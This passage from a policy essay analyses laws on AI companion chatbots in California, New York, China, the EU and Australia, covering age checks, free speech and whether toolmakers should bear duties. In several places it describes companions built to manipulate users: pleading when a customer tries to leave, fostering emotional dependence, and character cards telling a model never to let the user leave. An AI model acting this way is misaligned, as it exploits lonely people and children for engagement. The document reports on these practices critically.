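The two-hour limit equals the average daily use that Character.AI reported for its active users, so it would sharply reduce heavy use by teenagers. Advertisers may not use personal information from the chat to target a child, but they may still respond when the child mentions an interest in a product during the session. A business could therefore keep selling advertising, though it would have less user time to sell.

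The rules on data may matter more. An operator may not sell a child's chat data, and may use it only as needed to provide the service, protect users or obey the law. This could stop a company from using children's conversations to train a reward model meant to keep them talking. The company might argue that better replies are part of the service the child requested, and the law is unclear on whether they are.

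The law is likely to change products for adults much less. Eichen and Leong note that an operator that identifies and excludes minors has to comply only with the age-check rule and publish how it does so. An app that sells romance can't sensibly treat everyone as a child, so its cheapest course is to exclude children and leave the adult product alone. Luka could still sell an adult a simulated spouse, change its personality overnight and have it plead when the customer tries to leave. General consumer law would apply, but neither companion statute forbids any of these practices.

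Enforcement is also lighter for small sellers and small sums. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A family can sue for actual harm, but emotional harm must involve serious distress and financial harm must exceed $1,000. If a character talks a child into spending $400, the family can't sue under this statute over the money alone.

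Independent audits begin by 2029, but operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue don't need one before 2032. Ma estimates that companion apps together earned $150 million on mobile in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, one company would need about five sixths of the mobile companion app market to reach the threshold. The early audits will therefore mostly apply to large technology companies that also run chatbots, not to companion specialists like Chai.

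### Rules elsewhere

New York's companion statute requires reminders for adults and children at least every three hours during continuous use, but it doesn't restrict emotional manipulation. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, groups it with Connecticut's SB 5 and California's SB 243 as laws that together limit how companion companies can operate. Mills also notes that SB 243 gives people a right to sue without waiting for a regulator.

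In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed more direct rules for human-like AI services. The draft would require providers to look for signs of emotional dependence in users, including adults, and to intervene when they found them. Providers would also have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and could not make addiction or the replacement of human contact a design goal. Rules like these address the business itself, but to detect dependence, a company must analyse its customers' most private conversations, and it could use the same analysis to find out who is least likely to cancel.

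Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use deceptive techniques, or exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty, to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A farewell that keeps someone talking for another minute is unlikely to qualify, although months of such farewells might. The Act also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI unless this is obvious, an exception similar to the one in SB 243. The European Commission has planned a separate Digital Fairness Act on dark patterns and addictive design. Italy fined Luka under data protection law, which doesn't address either.

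In Australia, the lower house amended the Digital Duty of Care Bill to make services protect children from chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that the government supported the amendment, which doesn't stop children from using chatbots. Parliament passed the legislation on 25 November 2026, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* reports that critics had called the proposal "Orwellian" censorship. It will be hard to tell a chatbot that encourages dependence from one that is merely pleasant, and Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that people grow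 most attached to moderately warm models.

In September 2025, the FTC also ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm to children. Companies must answer such orders, but receiving one doesn't mean they are accused of breaking the law. The process can be slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020, and the resulting public report came out in September 2024.

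On 16 October 2025, Australia's eSafety sent notices to Chai, Character.AI, Nomi's maker Glimpse.AI, and Chub AI, whose site accepts the character cards that SillyTavern users exchange. It asked the companies about their safety systems for children. According to eSafety, most of the four did not refer users to support when users talked about suicide or self-harm, and the services were not doing enough to stop people generating child abuse material.

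After receiving a notice, Chub AI, a site for sharing characters, faced the same questions as companies that sell their own. Under SB 243, a site that lets visitors chat with the characters is plainly an operator. A site that only stores character cards for download is closer to a developer who publishes code, even though a card can contain instructions never to break character or let the user leave.

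### Age checks and free speech

Adam's Law relies on another California statute, the Digital Age Assurance Act. As Eichen and Leong explain, a phone or computer's operating system will ask for the user's age during account setup and then signal to each app whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or an adult. The law treats a developer whose app receives this signal as knowing the user's age range. If the girl in Connelly's suit had had such an account on her device, PolyBuzz could not have claimed not to know her age range. The signal reveals little about the user, but a child using a parent's phone will be identified as an adult.

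Determining a user's age is harder on websites, because a browser may not supply the signal. Regulations that California's attorney general proposed in May 2026 would let operators estimate age from a face, check an identity document or use cryptography that confirms only whether someone is a minor. Asking users to state their age would not be enough. Colorado's 2026 chatbot law is broader and requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service.

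The privacy objection to age checks is especially strong for companion apps. Muah.ai's customers faced extortion attempts after a leak of email addresses and sexual prompts, and the leak would have been much worse if it had included passports. Errors are another problem, since a face scan that mistakes 2% of a million adults for minors would force 20,000 people to show a document or lose access. Cryptographic checks would avoid most of the privacy risk if the company issuing the proof doesn't learn which site the customer is visiting. A good rule would also require operators to delete documents as soon as they had confirmed the user's age.

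Technology companies are already challenging California's related social media laws on free-speech grounds. Meta, TikTok and Google argue that a ban on personalised feeds for under-16s violates the First Amendment, according to Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* reports that the trade group NetChoice objects to mental health labels, which it says force services to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government.

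These arguments vary in strength when applied to companions. American courts are more tolerant of compulsory notices that are purely factual, and "this is an AI" is plainly factual. A warning that companions may not suit some minors is closer to an opinion. The limits on flattery and romantic interest are the most vulnerable to challenge, because they depend on what a character says. California could answer that these limits protect only children and regulate a product's behaviour. The trial judge in the Garcia case declined to call a chatbot's output speech at that stage. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornographic websites, which helps California with sexual companions but less with a chatbot that discusses loneliness.

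### Whether toolmakers should have duties

The case for regulating only operators is that they control the service and collect the money. An operator knows whether it charges by the minute, can read its own system prompt and can put a helpline on the screen. The developers of a free front end don't know who is using it, and users can delete any safeguard from open code. Volunteers who feared lawsuits might stop publishing, which would leave people more dependent on commercial companions. A duty to monitor would be worse, since it would require free software to report on private conversations. Developers also have a constitutional argument, because a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

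The first argument for placing duties on toolmakers is that some operators can't be found. UpGuard never learned who ran the servers that exposed erotic role-play, so a victim would have had nobody to sue. Small operators also overlook warnings in the documentation, as the exposed llama.cpp servers suggest. One developer who adds a crisis filter can protect the users of hundreds of sites whose owners would never have built one. Most people who neglect safety do so through inattention, so it matters little that an expert can remove the filter.

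SillyTavern's contributors are volunteers, but a16z was an investor in Character.AI when it published its kit, and firms such as Scrile and Dating Pro sell nearly finished sites. A legislature could require anyone who sells a companion kit to include a working crisis filter, switched on by default, without imposing the same duty on people who share code or weights for free. This rule would not cover a16z's free kit unless it also applied to businesses that give such kits away to promote their investments.

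A child's family could already try an ordinary negligence claim against a toolmaker that knew of a dangerous fault and hid it. Open-source licences usually disclaim liability, but a child who uses somebody else's website never agreed to the licence. The family would have to show that the toolmaker owed the child a duty of care and that the fault caused the harm, even though another person chose the model, wrote the character and put the site online.
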